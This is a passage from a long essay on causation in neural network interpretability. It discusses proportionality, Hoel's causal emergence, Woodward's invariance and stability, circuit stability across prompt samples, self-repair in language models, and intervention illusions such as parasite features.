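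Still, specificity of the cause is not quite the same as (P\*). Franklin-Hall's variable V (scarlet or cyan) has a specificity of 1, as RED does, because its value determines whether the pigeon pecks, yet (P\*) ranks V below RED. Gebharter and Eronen's framework excludes V through a separate assumption that every low-level state fixes some value of the coarse variable, since crimson fixes no value of V. The formula needs this restriction on the candidates to give Woodward's verdicts.

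The result does little to undermine Woodward's position. He claims that coarse and fine explanations do equally well under conditional irrelevance, and Gebharter and Eronen derive the same conclusion from their own measure. Their argument counts against the more ambitious claim that a coarse cause does something its realizer can't. They set practical considerations aside, but agree that a coarse explanation may be better because people can understand it, compute with it or apply it to more cases.

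In *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, Fang and Zhang call a proportional causal statement strictly more informative than a finer one. This seems to contradict Gebharter and Eronen, but Fang and Zhang mean the logical strength of bare causal claims, whereas Gebharter and Eronen ask how much a variable's value reduces uncertainty about the effect. T can be maximally informative in the first sense and only as informative as the pair in the second.

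Measures in bits also treat every distinction in the effect as equally valuable. Kinney and Lombrozo describe a way to value information by how much an agent would pay to learn which intervention had occurred before choosing what to do. Someone who wants to avoid lung cancer might pay no more to learn which brand a person smokes than to learn that the person smokes, even if some brands are slightly worse. In his reply, Woodward finds such tradeoffs plausible but doubts that there is a single correct rate for trading detail for simplicity.

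### Effective information and causal emergence

Hoel reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that a coarse description can carry more information than the complete fine-grained one. He calls this causal emergence. His measure, effective information, is the mutual information between the interventions on a system and its next state when an experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often. At a coarser level, the experimenter sets the system to each coarse state equally often. Setting the system to a coarse state means averaging over the fine states that make it up.

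His simplest example has eight states. Each of the first seven leads at random to one of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. The effective information is a little over half a bit, because most interventions have almost indistinguishable results. Merging the first seven into one state leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises the effective information to 1 bit.

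Hoel explains such gains by splitting the measure into two factors, size and effectiveness. Size is the logarithm of the number of states. Effectiveness falls when transitions are noisy and when different states lead to the same result, which he calls degeneracy. Merging states always reduces size, but it can raise effectiveness enough to outweigh the loss. This can happen even without noise. In a network of six deterministic logic gates, the measure rises from 2.43 bits in full detail to 3 bits at the best coarse level, because merging removes the degeneracy.

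The two-neuron network is also deterministic and degenerate, since ten states give "no" and six give "yes". When Hoel changes level, he normally redescribes the effect along with the cause. Holding the effect fixed as the yes/no answer isolates the cause variable's contribution.

| Variable | Information when the 16 states of the pair are equally likely (bits) | Information when the variable's own states are equally likely (bits) |
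|---|---|---|
| (h1, h2) | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| s | 0.954 | 0.985 |
| T | 0.954 | 1 |

The coarse variables score higher only in the last column, where the distribution differs from row to row. If the two values of T are equally likely, each "yes" state of the layer has a probability of 1/12 and each "no" state 1/20. If a researcher used those same probabilities to intervene on the pair, the pair would also carry 1 bit. Similarly, in the eight-state example, the two-state description also carries only a little over half a bit if its states are given the weights of 7/8 and 1/8 that the fine description implies.

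So there is no conflict with the data processing inequality, which compares variables under one shared distribution. Hoel accepts that his coarse variables depend on the fine ones. Aaronson's summary of the claim, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, is roughly that scientific reductionism is false, but *A primer on causal emergence* states that fixing everything at the lower scale fixes everything at the higher one.

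### Objections to equal weights

The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports the objection that there is no empirical basis for preferring a uniform distribution to any other. It links this objection to Dewhurst's *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), which questions whether the measure is really causal or emergent. According to the survey, Dewhurst thinks Hoel has identified a useful kind of explanation but no new causal powers.

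Hoel originally defended equal weights by comparing them to randomised trials. An experimenter assigns treatments at random so that the result reflects what each treatment does and not how common it is, and equal weights serve the same purpose. This is a good reason to separate the effect of a cause from its natural frequency, but it doesn't establish which states should have equal weights. Making the values of T equally likely makes the values of s unequally likely, and the comparison between levels depends on which of the two is weighted equally.

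*Causal Emergence* (2022) raises a different objection, that Hoel's method produces coarse variables whose interventions are seriously ambiguous. A made-up case shows how this can happen. Of eight states, one always gives "yes", one gives "yes" half the time and six never do. A variable that separates these three kinds of state has 0.667 bits of effective information. A cruder variable that groups the half-the-time state with the six scores higher, at 0.811 bits, even though setting it to its second value could give a 50% chance of "yes" or no chance, depending on which of the seven states results. The paper also objects that, on Hoel's account, dropping a variable from a model and then coarsening can give a different result from coarsening first.

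Replying later in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel concedes that a theory of emergence shouldn't rest on the uniform distribution. He still recommends that distribution, but says the new version of his theory can detect emergence without it. The gains in "causal primitives", which concern how sufficient and how necessary a cause is for its effect, appear under many distributions, including the observed one used at both levels.

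This answers the objection that emergence is always an artefact of switching distributions. But under one shared distribution, coarse-graining a variable cannot increase its information about a fixed effect, so any gain must be in something else, such as proportionality. In the first table, for example, moving from the pair to T raises proportionality from 0.239 to 1 under the same distribution, while the information about the answer stays at 0.954 bits.

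### A distribution for a trained network

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* notes that computing effective information requires both the fine-grained dynamics and a scheme for coarsening them, and that people rarely have both. With a trained network, they at least have the dynamics, and they can search for the scheme. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) looks for coarse variables that maximize effective information. A similar search over a network's activations would also have the problem of equal weights, and might favour a variable partly because it evened out rare and common states.

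Activations are close to continuous and have no obvious limits, so what counts as "equally likely" depends on the range and units chosen. For example, giving equal weight to all values of an activation does not give equal weight to all values of its square. In a layer with thousands of neurons, no input would produce more than a tiny fraction of the vectors in any such range, so the result would mostly describe how later layers respond to vectors that never occur.

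*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) sets out three possible distributions: the observed one, the maximum-entropy one (equal weights, in the simplest case), and a local one that covers small changes around an actual state. It warns that using the observed distribution loses the advantage of intervening over observing. Interchange interventions largely avoid this loss, because inserting an activation into an unrelated run breaks its correlation with the rest of the layer. This is why the figure for h1 fell from 1 bit to 0.299 bits in the opening example, although each of its values was as frequent as before.

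The most defensible choice for explaining what a network normally does is therefore the distribution of activations over a stated set of inputs, with the source of each swap drawn independently of the base. Gebharter and Eronen also use the frequencies with which values actually occur. The probabilities for every candidate variable should come from this one distribution, so that differences in score reflect only the variables. A local distribution suits a question about one particular output. For steering, the researcher could use the range of available strengths, since *Causal Geometry* (2020) argues that the best causal model depends on which interventions an experimenter can carry out.

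The choice of inputs still affects the figures. A perfect cause of refusal carries only 0.08 bits if the model refuses 1% of the prompts in a dataset, but 1 bit if it refuses half of them. Its specificity is 1 in both cases, so specificity is safer to compare across datasets.

The researcher also has to choose what to subtract the remaining uncertainty from. In *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) subtract it from the uncertainty about the effect before any intervention, and show that the result can be negative. Suppose inputs produce only the states (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0), equally often. The sum is always 3, so the answer is always "no" and there is no initial uncertainty. Setting h1 at random makes other sums possible and leaves 0.656 bits of uncertainty. h1 therefore scores −0.656 on their measure, compared with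 0.299 on that of Griffiths and colleagues. The counterpart of the data processing inequality also fails for their measure, so Gebharter and Eronen's argument against higher-level autonomy can't simply be restated in terms of it.

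## Invariance and stability: where a causal relation continues to hold

By Hooke's law, a stretched spring exerts a restoring force F = −kX, where X is the extension and k is a constant for springs of that kind. The formula can stop holding if someone stretches the spring until it deforms or snaps, which is a change to the cause, X. It can also stop holding if someone heats the spring to an extreme temperature, which is a change to a background condition that the formula doesn't mention. Invariance concerns the range of extensions over which the formula holds, and stability concerns the range of temperatures.

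The example comes from Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*. He does not always separate his terms this clearly, and Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, note that "invariance" is often used to mean stability too. They define a background circumstance as one about which the values of the cause and the effect give no explicit information.

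By this definition, the same fact can be background for one claim and part of the cause for another. For example, the claim that h1 causes the two-neuron network's answer fails when h2 is 0, so "h2 is 0" is a background condition for that claim. In the claim about the pair (h1, h2), the same fact is part of the cause. Moving to a finer variable can therefore make a hidden condition explicit.

### Why stability alone is not enough

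A relation can be very stable and still explain nothing. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, points out that "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true whatever the weather. But putting a penny in the pocket wouldn't turn it into a dime, so being in the pocket doesn't explain why a coin is a dime. Woodward (2001) makes the same point about the background radiation left over from the early universe, which is at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero in every region of space. Warming the radiation in one region would not warm it anywhere else, so the temperature of one region doesn't explain the temperature of another.

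Woodward concludes that explanation has both a threshold and a scale. To explain anything, a relation must hold under at least some interventions that change the cause. A relation that holds under a wider range of interventions supports deeper explanations, because we can use it to answer more what-if questions. Hooke's law meets the threshold, but Woodward agrees that its explanations are rather shallow. A direction in a network that matched the output on every dataset, but had no effect when a researcher overwrote it, would fall below the threshold, like the coins.

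### Explaining without laws

Most explanations in biology contain no law of nature in the usual philosophical sense of a universal law without exceptions, though many philosophers have held that every explanation needs one. Under Mendel's law of segregation, for example, half of an organism's sperm or egg cells carry one member of each pair of genes and half carry the other. The law has exceptions, since some genes end up in more than half of the cells, and it holds as widely as it does only because natural selection favoured organisms whose genes are divided this way.

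Biologists nevertheless use Mendel's law of segregation to explain why a harmful gene variant becomes rarer at a certain rate. The rate depends on how common the variant is and how much it harms its carriers. For the explanation to work, segregation has to continue as before when either of these factors changes in the population under study. It usually does, because making a variant rarer doesn't alter how cells divide. Woodward argues that this stability is enough, even if other populations don't follow the law or evolution might one day disrupt it in this one.

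Physics differs only in degree, since even Coulomb's law, which gives the force between electric charges, breaks down at very small distances, where quantum effects become important. A person can use a relation to explain things within the range where it holds, even if they can't say exactly where that range ends.

On this view, an explanation depends on what would happen to the *same* object under intervention, not on how other objects behave. Woodward gives the example of a neural circuit whose response to stimulation can be explanatory even if few other organisms share the circuit. By the same reasoning, a causal claim about one trained network can explain its outputs even if no other network works that way.

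This affects how much different failures should count. A new prompt, or damage elsewhere in the network, changes the conditions in which the same network operates. A network that starts training from different random weights (a different "seed"), or one with more neurons, is a different network. Further training is harder to classify, because people treat the result as the same model although its weights have changed.

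### Comparing degrees of invariance

Two relations are easy to rank by invariance when one holds under every intervention that the other does, and under some others. Woodward relies on comparisons of this kind and doesn't offer a general measure. Bourrat (2021), in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, tries to supply one from information theory. For each pair of a cause value and an effect value, he calculates how much setting the cause to its value raises or lowers the probability of the effect value, on a logarithmic scale. He then averages two standard deviations of these figures, one across the values of the cause and one across the values of the effect, and an average of zero means maximal invariance.

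Suppose a cause has six equally likely values and each of three effects follows from two of them. The cause then carries 1.58 bits of information about the effect. If there are instead four effects, two that follow from one value each and two that follow from two values each, the cause carries 1.92 bits, but the mapping is less even. Bourrat therefore counts the second relation as more informative but less invariant, which shows that his measure of invariance differs from fine control.

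It is less clear that Woodward means evenness by invariance. When the final unit of the two-neuron network outputs the score, the rule "add h1 and h2" holds in all sixteen states. But four states give a score of 3 and only one gives a score of 6, so the relation between the pair and the score is less than fully invariant by Bourrat's measure. In Woodward's original sense, Hooke's law is more invariant for a spring that obeys it over a longer range, whether or not the mapping is more even. Bourrat presents his measure as only one possible interpretation and says that information theory is poorly suited to quantities such as force and length.

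### Two ways to make a claim more stable

Suppose a gene makes people take risks, such as bungee-jumping. The claim "the gene causes bungee-jumping" is unstable because it holds only for people who live near a place to jump and can afford it. Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways to improve the claim. One is to say that the gene causes risk-taking, which holds in many more circumstances. They call this virtue breadth. The other is to keep the effect and state the conditions, by saying that the gene causes bungee-jumping where it is available and affordable. This claim applies to no more cases than the original, but it gives more information about which cases those are. They call this virtue guidance.

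The two can conflict. In one of their examples, a treatment usually cures patients with variant A of a gene. It cures some patients with variant B and harms others, and nobody can describe the difference between these two groups in a usable way. "The treatment causes recovery" covers the cured patients with variant B, but could lead a doctor to harm others with that variant. "Among patients with variant A, the treatment causes recovery" is safer to act on but leaves out the cures among patients with variant B. Which claim is better depends on whether the aim is to maximize benefits or to avoid harm.

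The later steps of a causal chain tend to be broader than the whole chain. For example, pregnancy can cause a blood clot in the lungs by way of thrombosis, but thrombosis has other causes too, so the link from thrombosis to the lung clot is broader than the link from pregnancy. If breadth were the only criterion, the best explanation of a network's output would cite whatever the final layer computes just before it, since that step works the same way for every prompt. That explanation would be extremely stable but nearly useless. By the criterion of guidance, a better explanation would cite earlier variables together with the conditions under which they matter.

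### Retraining the two-neuron network

In the two-neuron network, the same change can affect descriptions at different levels differently. Suppose further training doubles the weight on h1, leaves the weight on h2 unchanged and raises the threshold from 4 to 6, so that the answer is "yes" when 2·h1 + h2 is at least 6.

Only two of the sixteen answers change. State (1, 3) goes from "yes" to "no", and (3, 0) goes from "no" to "yes". But the sum s no longer screens off the neurons. States (1, 3) and (2, 2) both add up to 4, yet (1, 3) gives "no" and (2, 2) gives "yes". At s = 3, (3, 0) gives "yes" and the other three states give "no".

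The table shows how much information each variable carries about the answer when all sixteen states are equally likely. As before, T is 1 when h1 + h2 is at least 4.

| Variable | Before retraining (bits) | After retraining (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.299 | 0.704 |
| s = h1 + h2 | 0.954 | 0.579 |
| T | 0.954 | 0.418 |
| 2·h1 + h2 | 0.704 | 0.954 |
| (h1, h2) | 0.954 | 0.954 |

After retraining, the single neuron h1 carries more information than either s or T. The pair still determines the answer, as it always will in this network, but the old claim about how it does so is no longer correct. A complete list of the sixteen states and their old answers would now be wrong in two places, as often as the rule "yes if and only if T is 1". Correcting those two entries would fix the list, but no new rule based on s or T alone can restore full accuracy.

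One of the most limited claims holds under both the old rule and the new one. With h2 at 2, the answer is "no" when h1 is 0 or 1 and "yes" when h1 is 2 or 3.

Other variables would be more stable under other changes. If retraining only raised the original threshold from 4 to 5, s would still screen off the neurons but T would not. Suppose instead that a second network, trained from a different seed, had the original rule but stored in h2 what the first network stored in h1. Claims about how s and T affect the answer would carry over to the second network, but claims about what each neuron responds to would not. So whether fine or coarse variables are more stable depends on which part of the mechanism changes.

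Woodward calls a related property of equations coefficient invariance. Suppose a plant's height depends on fertilizer and water, each multiplied by its own coefficient. If the equation represents two separate mechanisms, it should be possible to change the effect of water without changing that of fertilizer. The weights in the two-neuron network have this property, because retraining doubled one and left the other unchanged. The sum s is a good variable only while the two weights are equal, so changing either one can make s unsuitable.

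### Other prompts and other samples

Real networks have too many components to write out in a table, so researchers often use automatic methods to find circuits. These methods treat a network as a graph whose edges carry activations from one component to another. To score an edge on one prompt, a program replaces the activation it carries with the one it would carry on an altered prompt, then measures the change in the output. The program averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the most important edges.

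Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuits depend on the prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on three standard tasks. The model has to identify who receives something (as in "Ann and Ben met, and Ben gave the book to"), make a verb agree with its subject, or name a year later than a given one.

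They varied the prompts by drawing 100 new samples from the original set (allowing repeats), generating fresh datasets of the same kind, and paraphrasing the prompts. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so 1 means identical circuits. Circuit error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different output from the full model.

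| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the original prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts disturbed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism stays the same when prompts are reworded, while the choice of edges is sensitive to which prompts are in the sample. A resampled dataset also contains only about 63% of the distinct originals, so it is effectively smaller. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the paraphrases didn't cover verb agreement. Circuits for that task had errors of about 75% in one of the Llama models, so leaving it out may account for much of the lower error under rewording.

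The results also depended on the search settings. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges. Their reported overlap of 0.086 works out at three shared edges, but their errors were almost the same, at 19% and 20%. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the prompts, the circuits also changed with the amount of noise.

These results concern the stability of a finding, not of a causal relation. Resampling prompts doesn't change anything inside the network. If two samples yield different circuits, the network may rely on different edges for different prompts, or the search may be unreliable. The high errors make an unreliable search hard to dismiss. For the task about Ann and Ben, every circuit in the instruction-tuned model disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so these circuits provide little evidence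 about whether the real mechanism is stable.

To separate the two possibilities, Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small, without the approximation that the search methods use to save time. An edge's effect still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation that was often close to half the average, and with the approximation it often exceeded the average. Some of the variation therefore comes from the network and its inputs, and the approximation adds more.

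Even the exact scores don't show that the underlying relation is unstable. In the two-neuron network, replacing h1 with its value from another state can change the score by anything from −3 to +3, although one extra unit of h1 always adds 1. Woodward makes the same point about his plant equation, where the total change in height can vary while the change per unit of water stays the same. A varying importance score could reflect a changing mechanism or a fixed mechanism with varying inputs. To tell which, a researcher would have to model how an edge's effect depends on what it carries and on what the other edges carry.

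Circuits from the Llama models varied more than circuits from the smaller GPT-2, and instruction tuning made little difference to how much they varied. These results suggest that the circuit search is less reliable in larger models, but they don't show whether the tuned model kept the circuits of the original, which would be the relevant test of stability under further training.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap across at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They add that their measure counts all edges equally, so a circuit with low overlap might still have a core of edges that stays the same while the others change. A researcher who found such a core could limit the claim to those edges.

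### Damage and self-repair

Damage elsewhere in the network is another change of background, and it can make a component's contribution grow. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct contribution to the score from which the model computes the probability of its preferred answer. The second was how far this score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

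They expected the second figure to be at least as large as the first, because removing a layer should also harm any later layers that rely on it. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In the examples they examined closely, one attention layer increased its contribution after they disabled an earlier one, partly making up for the loss. Some later layers that normally lowered the preferred answer's score also lowered it less. They called this the Hydra effect. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which disables random units during training and might have encouraged it to develop backups.

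Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then asked whether this happened when they disabled single attention heads on ordinary text. For one model, Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from its training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

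They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly in later layers, but it was incomplete and erratic. A model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token but not at all for the loss of the same head on another. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

Part of the effect comes from simple arithmetic. Before a model computes its output scores, it divides the final activation vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the head is disabled and S′ the divisor afterwards, then, when nothing else responds,

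change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Self-repair alone is therefore not evidence that a network contains a spare copy of the damaged component.

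The size of the effect also depends on how the researcher disables the head. One head showed the effect well. On the tokens where this head contributed most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time when the researcher replaced its output with its output from unrelated text, and every time when they set its output to zero.

These experiments are still valid interventions despite self-repair, because the later components lie on the path from the disabled head to the output, and an intervention leaves them free to respond. The drop after ablation measures the effect of removing the head once the rest of the network has responded, while the direct contribution measures what the effect would be if nothing downstream reacted. Both measurements can be correct, and a researcher who reports only one may make a head look more or less important than it is.

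The claim about the compensating component lacks stability because the component's contribution in the intact network doesn't predict its contribution once an earlier layer is damaged. An explanation that covers both situations has to include the state of the earlier layer, as Blanchard and colleagues would recommend when a claim gives too little guidance.

### When a finding should carry over

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi et al., 2026) starts from the worry that findings hold only where researchers tested them. For example, edits to a model's stored facts revert when someone rephrases the question, steering vectors have the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs, and probes fail on new data. Joshi and colleagues argue that these failures occur because several accounts of a network can fit all the evidence from the tested prompts and still disagree about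 other prompts. A finding should carry over only if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, rules out the accounts that disagree.

For example, the two rules for the two-neuron network agree whenever h1 and h2 are equal, so running more prompts that produce only such states would never distinguish them. A single input that produced the state (1, 3) would distinguish them.

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung concerns correlations, the middle one the average effects of interventions, and the top one what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half used wording that could suggest more than the method had shown. The study is a pilot, and its result depends on reading words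 such as "encodes" as causal, which not every writer intends.

They also hold that claims on the top rung are largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic for a single known prompt. A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. Méloux and colleagues rely on this when they calculate exact scores. Researchers cannot run this check on prompts that nobody has thought of, so the demand for stated assumptions is better justified there.

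Neel Nanda and others favour a more pragmatic approach, judging a method by whether it succeeds at practical test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. This is correct, but there is still a case for direct testing, because researchers who can test a method under the conditions where it will be used have less need for a theory of when results transfer. Such a theory also isn't ready to use, because Joshi and colleagues leave for future research the question of how to predict, before making an edit, which prompts it will carry over to.

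### Poor explanations and narrow ones

An unstable relation can still correctly explain an event. Blanchard and colleagues note that a causal claim needs to hold only in some circumstances, including the actual ones, to explain a single event. If the two-neuron network answered "yes" in state (1, 3) before retraining, it did so because s had reached 4. That explanation is still correct after retraining changes the rule.

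Whether instability is a fault depends on what the claim covers and whether anyone knows where it stops holding. If a direction controls refusal in English prompts but not in French ones, "this direction controls refusal in English" is a good explanation, though a narrow one. Without "in English", it would be a poor explanation because researchers wouldn't know where they could rely on it. A researcher may then find a deeper explanation by asking why French prompts differ, just as a spring's internal structure explains both why Hooke's law holds and why it breaks down.

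The hard case is a relation whose failures follow no known pattern, like the treatment that cures some patients with variant B and harms others. Such a relation may still explain each case that someone has tested by intervention. But it cannot support a prediction about the next prompt, so anyone using it to control a model would have to repeat the experiment for each prompt.

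## Variables that pass intervention tests without being used by the network

Suppose an electrician connects the wire from a doorbell to a lamp. Pressing the bell now lights the lamp, but this shows nothing about how the lamp worked before. The same problem can arise when a program searches a network's activations for a subspace that controls the output. The search keeps whatever gives the desired outputs, so it may create a control that the network never uses when nobody intervenes. The resulting variable is still a cause of the output by (M\*), because changing it changes the output, but it is a mistake to cite it when explaining the network's normal behaviour.

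### An idle direction joined to a dormant one

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how such a variable can arise from two directions in a layer. One is disconnected: its value differs between inputs, but it doesn't affect anything later in the network. The other is dormant: it could change the output, but its value is nearly the same for every input. Swapping either direction alone between two runs has little or no effect. Swapping a direction halfway between them can change the output, because the difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction then changes the value along the dormant one.

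They illustrate this with a network that copies a number x and has three hidden units, a, b and c. Units a and c both equal x, b is always 0, and the output is 2b + c. Unit a is therefore disconnected from the output, b is dormant, and c carries the number to the output. The table shows the results of running the network on x = 1 with activations swapped in from a run on x = 5.

| What the researcher swaps | (a, b, c) after the swap | Output |
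|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| a | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| b | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| c | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction halfway between a and b | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| a and b together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Between the two runs, *a* differs by 4 and *b* is the same. Swapping the halfway direction splits this difference equally between the two units, raising each by 2. The rise in *a* has no effect, but the rise in *b* adds 4 to the output. This direction would therefore get a perfect score on an interchange test, the same score as *c*.

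Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using the earlier task of predicting who receives something. For example, given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and which breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should add "Mary". Previous research had found that some attention heads pass on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. Between these two groups of heads is an MLP layer, a block of ordinary neurons, which seemed to contribute little to the task.

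They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the signal in this MLP layer and another in the residual stream, the running total of the components' outputs. They then swapped each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of 100% means no preference on average, and a larger fall means a preference for the wrong name.

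| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Answers that became the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

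Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, yet swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. Most of that effect disappeared without the disconnected part, which cannot affect anything on its own. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. (Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so here they removed the part that three heads known to use the signal don't read.)

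These results could also mean that the MLP layer contains two real signals that normally cancel, as in the copying network. There, swapping along the halfway direction raises the output from 1 to 5, swapping along the direction that raises a and lowers b takes it from 1 to −3, and swapping both leaves it at 1. Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer had learned. They also expect to find such a direction in any MLP layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all of those layers contained signals that cancelled.

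### The reply to the illusion argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that a disconnected part is not a sign of a bad variable. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and the next set of weights removes some of this variation. A direction that faithfully tracks the inputs' effect on activations will therefore usually have a disconnected part.

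Everyone agrees that unit c is the real route in the copying network, but the removal test would count it as an illusion. When the swap keeps only the part of c's direction that the output weights respond to, it raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

Makelov and colleagues get this result because the part of the direction they keep is shorter than the original and they don't rescale it to length 1, although swapping along a direction normally requires it. With rescaling, the output reaches 5, so c passes. The halfway direction also passes, so the test can't separate a good variable from a bad one in this network. They themselves call the distinction artificial in their example, because rotating the three units gives the halfway direction the role of c. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer's activations with those of other components. The test also gave clearly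 different results for the two directions in GPT-2, so the objection is much weaker against that experiment than against the example.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the experiment failed to find any relevant structure, because swapping the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that normally gets 91.6% right. They point out that the measure of preference can fall by half while behaviour hardly changes, for example when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components that each have an effect of this size could together reverse the answer.

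In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that would make a larger GPT-2 model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues have a stronger criticism of this experiment because each direction came from a single pair of facts, so the search only had to find a direction that produced the other fact's answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the first experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording.

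### Activations the network never reaches

Every input to the copying network gives b = 0 and a = c. Swapping the halfway direction produces the state (3, 2, 1), which no input could produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often take a network outside its normal range in this way.

Swapping coordinates between two normal activations can produce an activation outside the normal range. Suppose a layer's normal activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. One input produces the activation (r, 0) and another produces (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first activation with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because its distance from the origin is r√2. With enough swaps, this will happen for almost any shape except a box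 whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

They also measured the effect for three common methods: adding the average difference between two sets of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a variant of distributed alignment search. With all three methods, the altered activations differed more from normal activations than samples of normal activations differed from each other. Some patching experiments go further and multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

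An experiment can be valid even if it takes the network outside its normal range. The earlier swap that put the two-neuron network in the state (4.5, 1.5) was a fair test of s because the final unit responds only to the sum, which is the same as for (3, 3). Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless when later computations ignore them. But whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being tested, since a change that cancels out in a layer's total output could still mislead someone studying the contribution of a single weight.

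A departure is harmful when it activates a route that is inactive on normal inputs. The output may then confirm the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason, as it does when b rises to 2 in the copying network. The departure may also change behaviour that the researcher didn't test.

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues add a penalty during the search that keeps altered activations close to normal ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty brought altered activations closer to normal without making the interventions less accurate. On small artificial tasks, a version that targeted only the dimensions under study also made interventions work better outside the training conditions. However, a variable can be spurious even when the intervention leaves the network in a normal state.

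### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, ask what happens when the second direction isn't dormant. They imagine a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A search can still find a variable that makes the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

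Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and the model's number direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man" then gives the state (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (+1, −1). If we take the component of "the man" along a direction at 45° between gender and number, and replace it with the same component from "the woman", the state moves to (0, 0), which is halfway between singular and plural on the number direction. If the alignment map can stretch the space as well as rotate it, the swap can reach (+1, +1), and the model will produce a plural verb.

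That last state is the normal one for "the women", so penalizing unusual activations wouldn't prevent the mistake. The swap turns a difference in gender into a difference in number. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature when the two directions operate independently in the model. They regard the illusion in GPT-2 as a special case in which the first direction is disconnected and the second is dormant.

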